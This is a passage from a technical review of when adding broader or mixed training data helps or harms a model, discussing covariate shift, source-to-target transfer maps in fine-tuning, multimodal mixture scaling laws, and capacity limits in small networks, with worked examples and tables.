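Two other recent methods deal with a practical difficulty, which is that the density ratio is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Errors in the estimate then carry over into the model. Kato and colleagues add a separate, flexible estimate of $f^*$ and combine it with the weights, so that the result still converges to the right fit if only one of the two estimates does. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating the ratio altogether. They train the sum of two functions, $f+b$, on $n$ labelled source examples $(x_i,y_i)$, and penalise $b$ on $m$ unlabelled target inputs $\tilde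 x_j$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)+b(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m b(\tilde x_j)^2$$

After training, they discard $b$ and use $f$ alone. In the straight-line example, $f$ would be the line and $b$ a flexible curve. No target inputs lie between 1 and 3, so $b$ can absorb all of the line's misfit there without penalty. With unlimited data, $f$ converges to $x-\tfrac16$, the narrow line. Yamamoto and Wainwright report that this method performs better on the target than both unweighted training and exact weighting, in regression simulations and on a set of small photographs with altered inputs.

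Both methods use a flexible model during training and a simple one afterwards. This could suit a hospital that needs a readable formula, but it only works if the team has the data and computing power to train the flexible model.

### Missing inputs

A narrow design can also lack an input that the wider range makes necessary. Suppose the right answer depends on $x$, which the system receives, and on $z$, which it does not. The best it can do under squared error is to average over the values of $z$ that occur with $x$ in training:

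$$g_p(x)=\sum_z P_p(z\mid x)\,f^*(x,z)$$

The probabilities depend on the training mixture $p$, so this average changes with the mixture, just as the straight line did. But here a more flexible model would not prevent the change, because a larger network would only compute the same average more accurately.

Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a system that estimates a tumour's volume from a scan. In their simulation, the scan's brightness is the volume plus the dose of contrast agent the patient received, plus a little noise. Suppose one hospital always uses a dose that adds 2. Leaving the noise aside, its system can learn to subtract 2 and be exactly right. If the training data also includes an equal number of scans from a hospital where the dose adds 6, a brightness of 10 could mean a volume of 8 at the first hospital or 4 at the second. If the two are equally common, the best single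 answer is 6, which is wrong at both hospitals. Recording the dose and giving it to the system would remove the problem.

Robot control has a similar difficulty. Engineers often train a robot's controller in simulation, because practice there is cheap and breaks nothing. A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so they randomly vary its weights, frictions and delays, hoping that the real robot's conditions fall within the range. This method, called *domain randomisation*, deliberately broadens the training data. The controller usually cannot observe the quantities that the engineers vary.

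Suppose a controller has to push a block to a mark. The force it needs depends on friction, which it cannot measure, and training penalises the squared difference between the force applied and the force required. If the forces required in simulation are spread evenly between 8 and 12 newtons, the best fixed choice is 10. If the engineers widen the range to between 8 and 20, the best fixed choice becomes 14. In a factory whose block needs 10 newtons, the controller applied the correct force before the change and now pushes 40% too hard.

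A controller with memory can correct this error. Its first push may also be 14 newtons, but it can then work out the friction from the force it used and how far the block slid, and adjust the second push. The wider range then causes one bad push instead of a permanent error. Memory lets the controller infer the missing input as long as its past observations reveal the hidden condition and the first mistake isn't fatal, as it would be if the first push sent the block off the table.

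In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a controller entirely in simulation, widening the range of simulated conditions as the controller improved. The controller had a recurrent memory, which carries information from one moment to the next. When the researchers wiped this memory or changed the simulated physics partway through, performance dropped and then recovered. This suggests that the memory held information about current conditions, but it does not measure how much worse a controller without memory would have performed. The worked examples given to Wu and colleagues' forecasting network have a similar role to this memory.

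Wide randomisation can still be the right choice for a controller without memory. The factory in the example knew that its block needed 10 newtons. If it had known only that the required force was between 8 and 20 newtons, 14 would have been a reasonable choice, and a controller trained on the range from 8 to 12 might have failed completely.

### Whether flexible models make the problem disappear

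Replacing the straight line with a more complex model, as many engineers would suggest, does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) report the criticism that importance weighting is unnecessary if the model is complex enough. They reply that a very complex model has a huge variance, so in practice one needs a model of intermediate complexity. Choosing that model is also difficult under covariate shift, because the usual validation score measures performance on the wrong inputs. In the straight-line example, a score computed over the whole range from 0 to 3 would favour the wide line (0.45 against 6.23), although it is 81 times worse at the job.

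Later theory has strengthened the objection. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training answers most probable. They prove that for a large class of correctly specified models, given enough data, its excess error on the target is at most of the order of

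$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target, which measure how precisely inputs from each would determine the parameters. In the example above, this trace is 3 for the quadratic trained on narrow data and $\tfrac{31}{9}$ for the quadratic trained on wide data. Multiplying by the noise variance and dividing by the number of points gives the table's $300/n$ and $115/n$. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method using the same source data can do better by more than a constant factor. Weighting is therefore unnecessary in this setting and can waste data. They argue that the setting is increasingly relevant, because large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified.

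The worry about variance also looks weaker than it did in 2008. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, analyse networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output. Once these networks have more parameters than they need to fit the data, adding more never increases the bias, the variance or the total error on shifted inputs. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear true relation, but the paper notes that others had already seen the same benefit in practical models on real data.

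Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smoked, using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 others whose ages sometimes differed from those in training. When the ages differed, reweighting improved the linear model but worsened gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. This was apparently because gradient boosting had already captured the relation at all ages, so the weights only added variance. Gradient boosting was more accurate than the linear model with and without the age shift. But both methods were less accurate when trained on a different age group from the one in the test, so flexibility did not entirely remove the effect of the training range.

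This evidence is a good reason to use a flexible model when one is available, but it does not help a team whose system has to fit on a small chip or produce a formula that doctors can check. Experiments are needed to determine how much a neural network's limited size makes it behave like the straight line. The argument from large models also has a gap, because "approximately" well specified may not be close enough.

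Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how a small misfit can grow. Suppose the model family contains a function that is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, and let $C$ be the largest value of the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. The good function's squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ on any target. Yet ordinary least squares can choose a different function, whose error on the target is almost

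$$C\,\varepsilon^2$$

even with unlimited data. They call this *misspecification amplification*.

In one example, a target makes up 1% of a broad training pool, so that $C=100$, and the family contains only two functions. The first is off by 0.05 everywhere, which gives it a squared error of 0.0025. The second is exactly right on the other 99% of the pool and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the target. Its average squared error over the pool is slightly less than $0.01\times0.25=0.0025$, so least squares selects it. Its squared error on the target is almost 0.25, or almost 100 times that of the first function. A specialised system faces this risk when broad sources outnumber its original data. The example is a worst case built to show that the harm is possible, and many families of functions will contain nothing like the second function.

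Amortila and colleagues also propose a remedy, *disagreement-based regression*, which compares two candidate functions only at inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least $3\varepsilon$. In the example, the candidates differ by only 0.05 on the 99% of the pool outside the target, so the method ignores those inputs. On the target they differ by at least 0.4, and the first function fits better there. In general, the method chooses the function that does least badly in its worst comparison with another candidate. With unlimited data, its error is a constant multiple of $\varepsilon^2$ whatever the value of $C$, and the method needs no knowledge of the target.

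The remedy still works only if the family contains a function close to the truth across the whole wider range. For the curve $x^2$, the best straight line between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.125. Between 0 and 3, every straight line is off by at least 1.125 somewhere, so $\varepsilon$ becomes nine times larger and the guarantee is of little use.

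## The case that harm depends on which data are added

A straight line fitted to the part of a curve where it will be used becomes less accurate there if points from a distant part are added, but more accurate if the same number of points are added from the part where it is used. Proponents of this view consider such cases typical. They hold that breadth in itself neither helps nor harms, and that how well a broad mixture does depends on the effect of each source in it.

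### A map of sources and targets

The most direct evidence comes from Siboni and Rostami, who set out to measure the effect of each type of exercise on every other. They used a language model to turn passages from 110 papers on motor control and its disorders, all from a single research consortium, into eight types of exercise. These included definitions, multi-hop questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, term matching, causal explanations and critiques of a study's methods. Because all eight types came from the same papers, they differed mainly in what they asked. The 88 oldest papers supplied the training data and the 22 newest supplied 14,618 test items.

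Each mixture left out the type it would be tested on and kept to the fixed budget of 6,000 examples. The study took 751 fine-tuning runs on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion.

Write $y_T(M)$ for the accuracy on target $T$ after training on a set of sources $M$, and let $z_S$ be 1 if source $S$ is in the set and 0 if it is not. Siboni and Rostami fitted the additive model

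$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_{S}\beta_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_T$ is a constant for the target, $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the effect of including source $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The model assumes that the effects simply add up, so no source changes the effect of another. Because the budget is fixed, $\beta_{S\to T}$ also contains the effect of taking examples away from the other sources. For most purposes the researchers subtract the target's average coefficient. What remains is the change in accuracy when a particular source replaces an average one, and the table of these values is the *transfer map*.

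On the 32-billion-parameter model, using definitions in place of an average source raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, but using multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The second coefficient was also negative before the average source's effect was subtracted, at −1.9, so adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions outright, not only relative to other sources.

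Of the 28 pairs of exercise types, 14 had effects that clearly differed between the two directions, but only 3 had clearly opposite signs. On the Mistral model the numbers were 13 and 4. Even without opposite signs, such differences are a problem for the common practice of choosing the training sources most similar to the target. The similarity score between definitions and multi-hop questions, for example, is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on direction.

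### One source that cancels the others

Training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions the most, by 9.7 points on the large Qwen3 model and by almost as much on Mistral. Before any fine-tuning, the Qwen3 model answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Training on all seven other types of data raised this only to 22%, but training on the same mixture without critiques raised it to 32%.

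This comparison nearly meets Wang and colleagues' baseline, except that adding the seventh source reduced each of the other six from 1,000 examples to about 857. That reduction is unlikely to explain a fall of ten points.

Siboni and Rostami then used the map to select data. Their rule keeps every source whose original coefficient is positive and drops the rest. For multi-hop questions, it kept definitions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, term matching and causal explanations, and accuracy rose from 22% to 34%. For critiques, where multi-hop questions were the interfering source, accuracy rose from 8% to 16%. However, across eight such selections, accuracy on the other tasks was on average 2.4 points lower than with the full mixture. This loss is acceptable in a system with a single job, but might not be in a general assistant.

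The scores come from an automated rule that counts an answer as correct if its meaning is close enough to that of a reference answer, which a language model also wrote. Some of the measured harm could therefore reflect a change in the style of the answers. When the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, barely changed, while two smaller ones disappeared or became losses. The interference from critiques is therefore much better established than the small entries in the map.

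### What a gain from more tasks shows

Engineers who train on every available task often cite experiments in which accuracy rose with the number of tasks. Siboni and Rostami prove that such experiments cannot support the practice. The number of sources in a mixture, $d$, is just the sum of the $z_S$. Suppose breadth itself adds a bonus of $\gamma$ per source. The total effect of a mixture is then

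$$\gamma d+\sum_S\beta_S\,z_S=\sum_S(\gamma+\beta_S)\,z_S$$

so the data can reveal only the sum $\gamma+\beta_S$ for each source, and not how much of it is due to breadth. A model in which breadth gives a bonus of two points per source fits the data exactly as well as one without the bonus in which every source is two points better. When each source may have its own effect, "more sources help" and "the average source helps" are the same claim.

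Suppose three sources change accuracy by +6, +3 and −3 points. Mixtures of one source gain 2 points on average, mixtures of two gain 4, and the mixture of all three gains 6. The best mixture contains only the first two sources and gains 9, but someone who saw only a graph of average accuracy against the number of sources would add all three, because the average rises steadily.

In the fine-tuning runs, which sources a mixture contained predicted accuracy far better than how many it contained. For mixtures left out of the fit, the identity of the sources explained 77% of the variance within targets on the large Qwen3 model, compared with 11% for their number. On Mistral the figures were 75% and less than 1%. Accuracy on definitions fell as mixtures grew, so breadth brought no general benefit. The 77% comes from a simplified model that adds up the separate effects of the sources, and allowing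 each pair of sources to interact raised it to 84%.

The same reasoning applies to the forecasting networks of Wu and colleagues. Their good results with twenty sources show that the sources were useful on the whole, but some may still have harmed the traffic forecasts, and the published comparison would not reveal it.

### The same map in small and large models

If the critiques did harm because the model ran out of capacity, they should harm a much larger model less. Siboni and Rostami fitted separate maps for models of five sizes, the largest 53 times the smallest. At every size, critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.3 to 11.6 points, and definitions raised it by 4.4 to 5.8. The maps of the four smaller models correlated with that of the largest at 0.76 to 0.92, and the correlation did not tend to rise as the sizes got closer.

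The choice of data also carried over to the four smaller models. When the researchers trained them on the mixtures selected using the 32-billion-parameter map, these mixtures beat the full set of sources in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points.

This is good evidence that model size does not fully explain harm. Its one weakness is that all the runs used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. The rank, which limits how complex the added changes can be, was 16 at every size. The capacity for new learning therefore grew more slowly than the models did, and full fine-tuning might show a stronger benefit from size.

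The map carried over less well to new text. The map for a second corpus, 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, had a correlation with the first of 0.55 for the same Qwen3 model and 0.28 for Mistral. Critiques were still the worst source for multi-hop questions, but mixtures chosen using the map did no better than the broadest ones. The second corpus had about a tenth as many test items and much less training material, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is noise. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data. Their results across models support this but do not identify which property of the data matters.

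### Text, images and sound

The eight exercise types are close relatives. With sources as different as text, images and sound, the identity of the source might be expected to matter even more. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, tested this with 268 training runs on models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss on each kind of data. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, the loss on kind $m$ is

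$$L_m=E_m+\frac{A_m}{\big[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\big]^{a_m}}+\frac{B_m}{\big[D_m\,e^{\sum_{k\ne m}v_{k\to m}h_k}\big]^{b_m}}$$

Here $E_m$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_m$ is the amount of data of kind $m$, and $h_m$ is its share of the mixture. The other letters are fitted constants. The middle term describes competition for capacity. If $c_m$ is negative, other data reduce the number of parameters effectively available to kind $m$. The last term contains a directed effect for each source. If $v_{k\to m}$ is negative, adding data of kind $k$ has the same effect as removing some data of kind $m$.

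The effect of images on text was −0.56. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, this is roughly equivalent to losing 50 billion text tokens. Images interfered even more with sound, at −0.80, while sound slightly helped both text and images.

Some of these numbers are unstable. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the formula with one model size left out at a time, each of the two effects of sound varied by more than its average, so even their signs are uncertain. The effect of text on sound changed from −0.10 to an average of −0.41. It was −1.58 in a fit to only the two smallest models, and in that fit the effect of images on text almost disappeared. The strong effect of images on sound was much steadier.

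When the researchers removed the six directed effects from the formula, the average error of the fit hardly changed, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing the three capacity coefficients raised the average error by 38%. The capacity term depends only on the total share of other data, not on its kind. For these broad categories, the amount of other data therefore explained more than its kind did, which counts against the strong claim that only the kind matters.

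The experiment is a weak test of the difference, however. In a mixture of two kinds of data, the share of the other source is $1-h_m$, so both effects grow together, and the fit can separate them only through differences in model size and amount of data. The categories may also be too coarse, because the sign of a source's effect depended on how the target task was defined. Text appeared to harm performance on images, with a coefficient of −0.58. When the researchers split the image task in two, text helped with understanding images (+0.40) but interfered with generating them (−0.72).

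### When the target or the training method changes the sign

Adding the same data can make a small network worse at predicting some properties and better at predicting others. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict three properties of an alloy from its composition, using 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 of whether the alloy forms a glass-like solid. Compared with a separate network for each property, a network with shared layers explained less of the variation in hardness (69% instead of 83%) and in resistivity (84% instead of 90%), but it identified more of the glass-forming alloys (72% instead of 62%).

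The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A classifier can find more glass-formers by labelling more candidates as positive. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for a positive label, fell slightly from 0.923 to 0.912.

Kang then switched to a training method that removed the conflicting part of the updates for two properties whenever they pulled the shared parameters in opposing directions. The shared network now explained 85.5% of the variation in hardness, more than the separate network did. The added data had not changed, so the harm must have depended partly on the training method. This suggests that a team should try a different training method before discarding a data source, although Kang's results come from one dataset.

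A source can also do harm by making a useful clue less reliable. In *When More Data Hurts*, Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) studied systems that translate a user's request into a command. Engineers keep adding commands to such systems while the rest of the training set grows. On two standard tasks and with several common models, accuracy on the new commands often fell as the dataset grew. The new commands' small share of the examples did not fully explain the fall.

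One of the new commands was FindManager. Suppose the word "manager" appears in 100 training requests and 90 of them use this command. A model can do well by relying on the word alone. If the engineers then add 900 requests that contain "manager" but use other commands, such as reminders to email the office manager, only 9% of the requests with the word use FindManager. A person reading the whole request can tell which command is right as easily as before, but a model that relies on the word is now usually wrong to choose FindManager.

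Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this *source signal dilution*. When they removed the diluting examples, the fall in accuracy largely disappeared, which supports their explanation and shows that the harm came from particular examples in the larger dataset. *When More Data Hurts* argues that removal treats the symptoms and is not a scalable solution. Removal also deletes correct examples that the system may need for its other commands.

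### When the remedy is to add data

Training data can be chosen without removing any. Kumar (2026), in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, fine-tuned nine language models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, to give probabilities for short decision questions. One finance dataset had questions about applying a written policy, and another had questions about how share prices would move. Models trained on only one of these datasets scored 9 to 45 points lower on a general benchmark than the same models trained on general questions. The losses tended to be smaller in the larger models.

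Kumar then combined the two finance datasets with the general one and trained models of two sizes on the result, without any special weighting.

| Model | General benchmark, general data only | General benchmark, all data | Policy questions, policy data only | Policy questions, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 80.8% | 81.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 3.7 billion parameters | 82.5% | 83.4% | 100% | 100% |

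Plain mixing therefore removed the general loss in models that are small by current standards, and three repeats at the smaller size gave the same result. The drawbacks were modest. Accuracy on a second, unfamiliar benchmark fell by about one point, and the probabilities for share prices became less reliable. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 2.6 to 4.4 points.

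The finance tasks left little room to detect harm to accuracy. The trained models were already almost perfect on the policy questions, and none predicted share prices clearly better than a table of past frequencies. The general benchmark is more informative because a fall in its scores would have been visible. Adding more than 17,000 finance questions to the general data caused no measurable loss on that benchmark. This contradicts the claim that any broadening harms a small model, but it shows only that these three datasets were compatible.

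### How much weight a source deserves

Between leaving a source out and counting it fully, there are many possible weights. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived an upper limit on the error for each choice. Their result concerns systems that sort inputs into two classes. Suppose there are $n$ labelled examples, a fraction $s$ of them from the target, and that training minimises $w$ times the average error on the target examples plus $1-w$ times the average error on the source examples. If $\hat h$ is the resulting function and $h_T^*$ is the best function in the family for the target, then with high probability

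$$R_T(\hat h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+4\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{s}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-s}}\;\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}+2(1-w)\,(\Delta+\lambda)$$

This form assumes plenty of unlabelled inputs from both source and target.

The first term on the right is the lowest target error that the model's form allows. No choice of data can reduce it.

The second term is chance error. $V$ grows with the flexibility of the family, and only slowly with $n$. If every example has equal weight, $w=s$ and the first square root is 1, so the chance error is that of $n$ examples. If the source examples have no weight, $w=1$ and the square root becomes $1/\sqrt{s}$. When a tenth of the examples come from the target, ignoring the source makes this term about three times as large.

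The third term is the penalty for using the source, and it disappears when $w=1$. It has two parts:

- $\Delta$ compares the inputs. Any two functions in the family disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of functions. Engineers can estimate it without knowing any right answers.
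- $\lambda$ compares the answers. It is the smallest total error on source and target that any single function in the family can achieve. If one function does well on both, $\lambda$ is near zero. If the source contradicts the target, or the family is too narrow to fit both, $\lambda$ is large.

A more flexible family can reduce $\lambda$, but it increases $V$ and may increase $\Delta$. The penalty from the same source can therefore be much larger for a simple formula than for a large network, as in the example of the straight line and the quadratic.

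Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero shows when the source should count for nothing. The limit is lowest at $w=1$ once the number of target examples, $sn$, reaches

$$\frac{4V}{(\Delta+\lambda)^2}$$

For a linear classifier with nine inputs, 100,000 examples in total and 95% confidence, $V$ is about 254. If $\Delta+\lambda=0.2$, the source is worth using only with fewer than about 25,000 target examples. Halving the mismatch would roughly quadruple that number.

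The formula is less useful in practice. At 25,000 target examples, it guarantees only that the error is within 0.4 of the best possible, which is a very weak guarantee when guessing gives an error of 0.5. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires labelled target data. Both $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ stay the same when source and target are swapped, so for equal amounts of data the penalty is identical in both directions. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it is consistent with the opposite signs that Siboni and Rostami found, but nobody could have used it to predict them.

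### What the data alone cannot reveal

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2022), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved a limit on how well any algorithm can be guaranteed to identify the useful sources among many and combine them in the best way. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. They varied the number of sources, $N$, and the number of examples per source, $n$.

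In many such situations, a learner that knew how informative each source was could reduce its error by using more sources, even with $n$ fixed. According to the theorem, no algorithm given only the examples can guarantee this improvement across the whole class of situations.

Suppose 50 sources always give the right answer to a yes-or-no question, 10,000 others answer by tossing a coin, and each source supplies one example. The coin-tossers don't contradict the good sources, because both answers predict a coin toss equally well. But the good sources give the right answer a lead of only 50 votes, and chance typically shifts the balance among the coin-tossers by about 100, so a majority vote over all the sources is right only about 69% of the time. The 50 good sources alone would always give the right answer, but one example from each source isn't enough to identify them.

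The theorem rules out a universal guarantee that more sources will help when each source is small and the algorithm has no outside information about them. Pooling may still usually work, an algorithm may succeed on a particular collection of sources, and more examples per source could help. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that a simple procedure comes near the best possible result when given a ranking of the sources by their closeness to the target. The best combination may leave out some sources even though they all share the same best classifier.

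### Whether anyone can predict the harm

The claim that harm depends on the source is of little use unless researchers can identify a harmful source before it does damage. The transfer map passed a reasonable test of this. Siboni and Rostami recorded its predictions for eight comparisons between a selected mixture and the full one before carrying out the test runs. For three of the comparisons, the map was based partly on runs with the selected mixture, but leaving those runs out changed the predictions by at most 0.22 points. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for assuming no difference and more than 9 for predicting from the number of sources, which wrongly implied that the smaller mixtures would do worse. In two comparisons the map predicted a small gain and the result was a small loss, though neither loss was distinguishable from zero.

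These predictions covered mixtures of sources whose effects the researchers had already measured on the same target. On multi-hop questions and critiques in the neuroscience corpus, mixtures chosen by inspecting the data for similarity to the target scored 3 to 10 points lower than mixtures chosen with the map. In practice, the extra knowledge that Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem requires therefore has to come from training runs or from people who know the sources.

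Whether such testing is practical depends on the system. A set of 24 runs gave almost the same benefit as the full set of mixtures, and took about 22 hours on one processor for the largest model. A team that fine-tunes a specialised system can easily manage that. If it has only two or three candidate sources, it can train with and without each one and compare the results on held-back target examples. Training large models from scratch takes far more computation. The runs behind the formula for text, images and sound took about 300,000 processor-hours.

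The map also failed one of its tests. Siboni and Rostami trained models on two sources in consecutive blocks and predicted that accuracy would be higher when the more helpful source came last. This held for only one of the five pairs in the main test, while three gave no clear result and one showed the opposite. In the successful pair, definitions and critiques, reordering the same examples changed accuracy on multi-hop questions by 8 to 10 points. A fixed effect for each source cannot explain that change. Siboni and Rostami do not explain why one type of exercise interferes with another, and until someone does, a team that changes its corpus will have to measure the effects again.

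## Whether larger models escape the harm: controlled experiments

If broad data harms a system only because the system is too small, a large enough version of the same design should avoid the harm. Siboni and Rostami's transfer map changed little between their smallest and largest models, which counts against this explanation, but they trained only a small set of added parameters in each model. In several experiments that trained whole models from scratch, by contrast, a small model learned nothing from a source that a larger model learned well.

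Most of these experiments use invented tasks or facts, so the researchers know exactly how often each one appears in training and roughly how much a model has to store to get it right.

### Which features a small network keeps

Huang and colleagues prove their result about limited capacity for a network that handles several regression tasks. The network turns each input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its *width*, and a separate output stage for each task computes the answer from them. A label tells the network which task it is doing. Each task depends on its own set of features. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of feature $j$ in task $k$ is the error that the network makes on that task by leaving the feature out. If task $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, the average loss with unlimited data is

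$$L_N=\sum_{(k,j)\ \text{left out}}\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Each feature takes up one of the $N$ places regardless of its task, so keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility, $\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$, gives the lowest loss.

Suppose engineers build a network for one task, then retrain it on a pool in which 5% of the examples come from that task and 95% come from a new one. Each task has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

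| Feature | Strength | Utility in the new task (95%) | Utility in the original job (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 keeps the first four features of the new task and none from the original job, because the new task's fourth feature (0.059) ranks above the original job's first (0.050). Its answers on the original job are no better than always guessing the average. Trained on that job alone, the same network would have kept four of its features and explained 97% of the variation in the answers. At width 5 the pooled network also keeps the original job's first feature, which explains 68% of the variation. The sixth feature it keeps is from the new task, and it matches the width-4 specialist only at width 9.

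This is negative transfer by Wang and colleagues' baseline, even though data is unlimited and the tasks don't contradict each other. The harm is also very one-sided. At width 4, the new task loses nothing from sharing the network with the original task, so the task with the small share is the one harmed. A team that adds a little outside data to a large original dataset therefore risks much less than one that adds a small original dataset to a large pool.

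The example also gives the share that the original job needs. At width $N$, its first feature displaces the weakest feature of the other task when $\pi>(1-\pi)/N^2$, or

$$\pi>\frac{1}{N^2+1}$$

This is 20% at width 2 and about 6% at width 4. If the list of features continued in the same pattern, it would be 1% at width 10. The team can therefore save the job by widening the network or by giving the job a larger share of the examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's share may be more efficient.

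In tests of the ranking on mixtures of 32 tasks, the measured losses closely followed the prediction. In the simplest version, where each task needed a single feature, a network of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most frequent tasks. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help the network learn the remaining tasks.

### Forgetting between examples

The ranking describes the best solution for a given width. Huang and colleagues also work out how small training updates lead there, using a single neuron that serves two tasks. The neuron can point towards the common task, towards the rare one, or somewhere in between. If $\theta$ is its angle away from the common task, the losses on the common and rare tasks are $\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$. Each common example reduces a small angle by a factor of about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the update, so after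 $G$ common examples

$$\theta_G\approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and one rare example in every hundred, the 99 common examples in between shrink the angle to 14% of its previous size. The next rare example then increases the remaining angle by about 2%, so the neuron keeps relearning the rare task from almost nothing, however long training lasts.

A second neuron changes this. In a simulation where the rare task supplied 10% of the examples, one neuron alone settled on the common task, while two neurons divided the tasks between them. The general reason is that a task changes the network only through the errors the network still makes on it. Write $\delta$ for the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet explained and $\lambda_1$ for the largest utility among their features. Huang and colleagues prove that the update from the common tasks is never larger than

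$$2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta}$$

A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely. The updates from those tasks then shrink, so the network retains what it learns from a rare example until the next one appears. In a narrow network, $\delta$ stays large, and updates from the common tasks keep overwriting what the network learns from rare examples.

One experiment separated the effect of forgetting from the effect of how often the rare task appeared. The researchers withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall share stayed the same. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task after longer gaps, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. A team with a small model might therefore benefit from spreading its target examples evenly through training.

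Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. They trained OLMo models, an openly published design, at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, both based on 100 random words that had each been given a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of the words and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first word's number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to predict the word whose number was the sum of the two, with 100 subtracted if the sum went over 99. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half, so memorising the training pairs was not enough.

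The tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. When the comparison task appeared ten to a hundred times per batch, models of different sizes that were equally good at general text were also about equally good at the task, though the larger ones got there sooner. At one example per batch, the models stopped improving on the task one after another, starting with the smallest, while the larger ones continued to improve.

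The updates inside the models fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues looked at the neurons that mattered most to the comparison task and measured how far updates from ordinary text pointed along the direction that would improve it, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero (±0.02). In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 (±0.09) and varied widely from batch to batch. The researchers attribute this to random collisions, so the positive average doesn't mean that ordinary text helped the model learn the task.

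These runs show that, in realistic training, increasing model size can have the same effect as increasing task frequency. They are weaker evidence about harm in Wang and colleagues' sense, because they don't compare a small model trained with the ordinary text to one trained without it. Only the larger models got the addition task right on new pairs, and only when it was frequent, so the smallest models might have failed at addition even without competition. The toy networks are better evidence about harm because each of them could learn every task separately.

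### Biographies in a sea of web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found an even sharper effect with facts. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They then trained language models with the Pythia architecture on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages. To test the models, they asked for details such as where a particular person was born, and counted only exact answers.

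The figures below, averaged over three runs, show how recall depended on the biographies' share of the mixture for a model with 70 million parameters and a fixed budget of 32 billion tokens.

| Share of biographies | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.4%, so with a share of 20% or less the model had learned nothing measurable about anyone.

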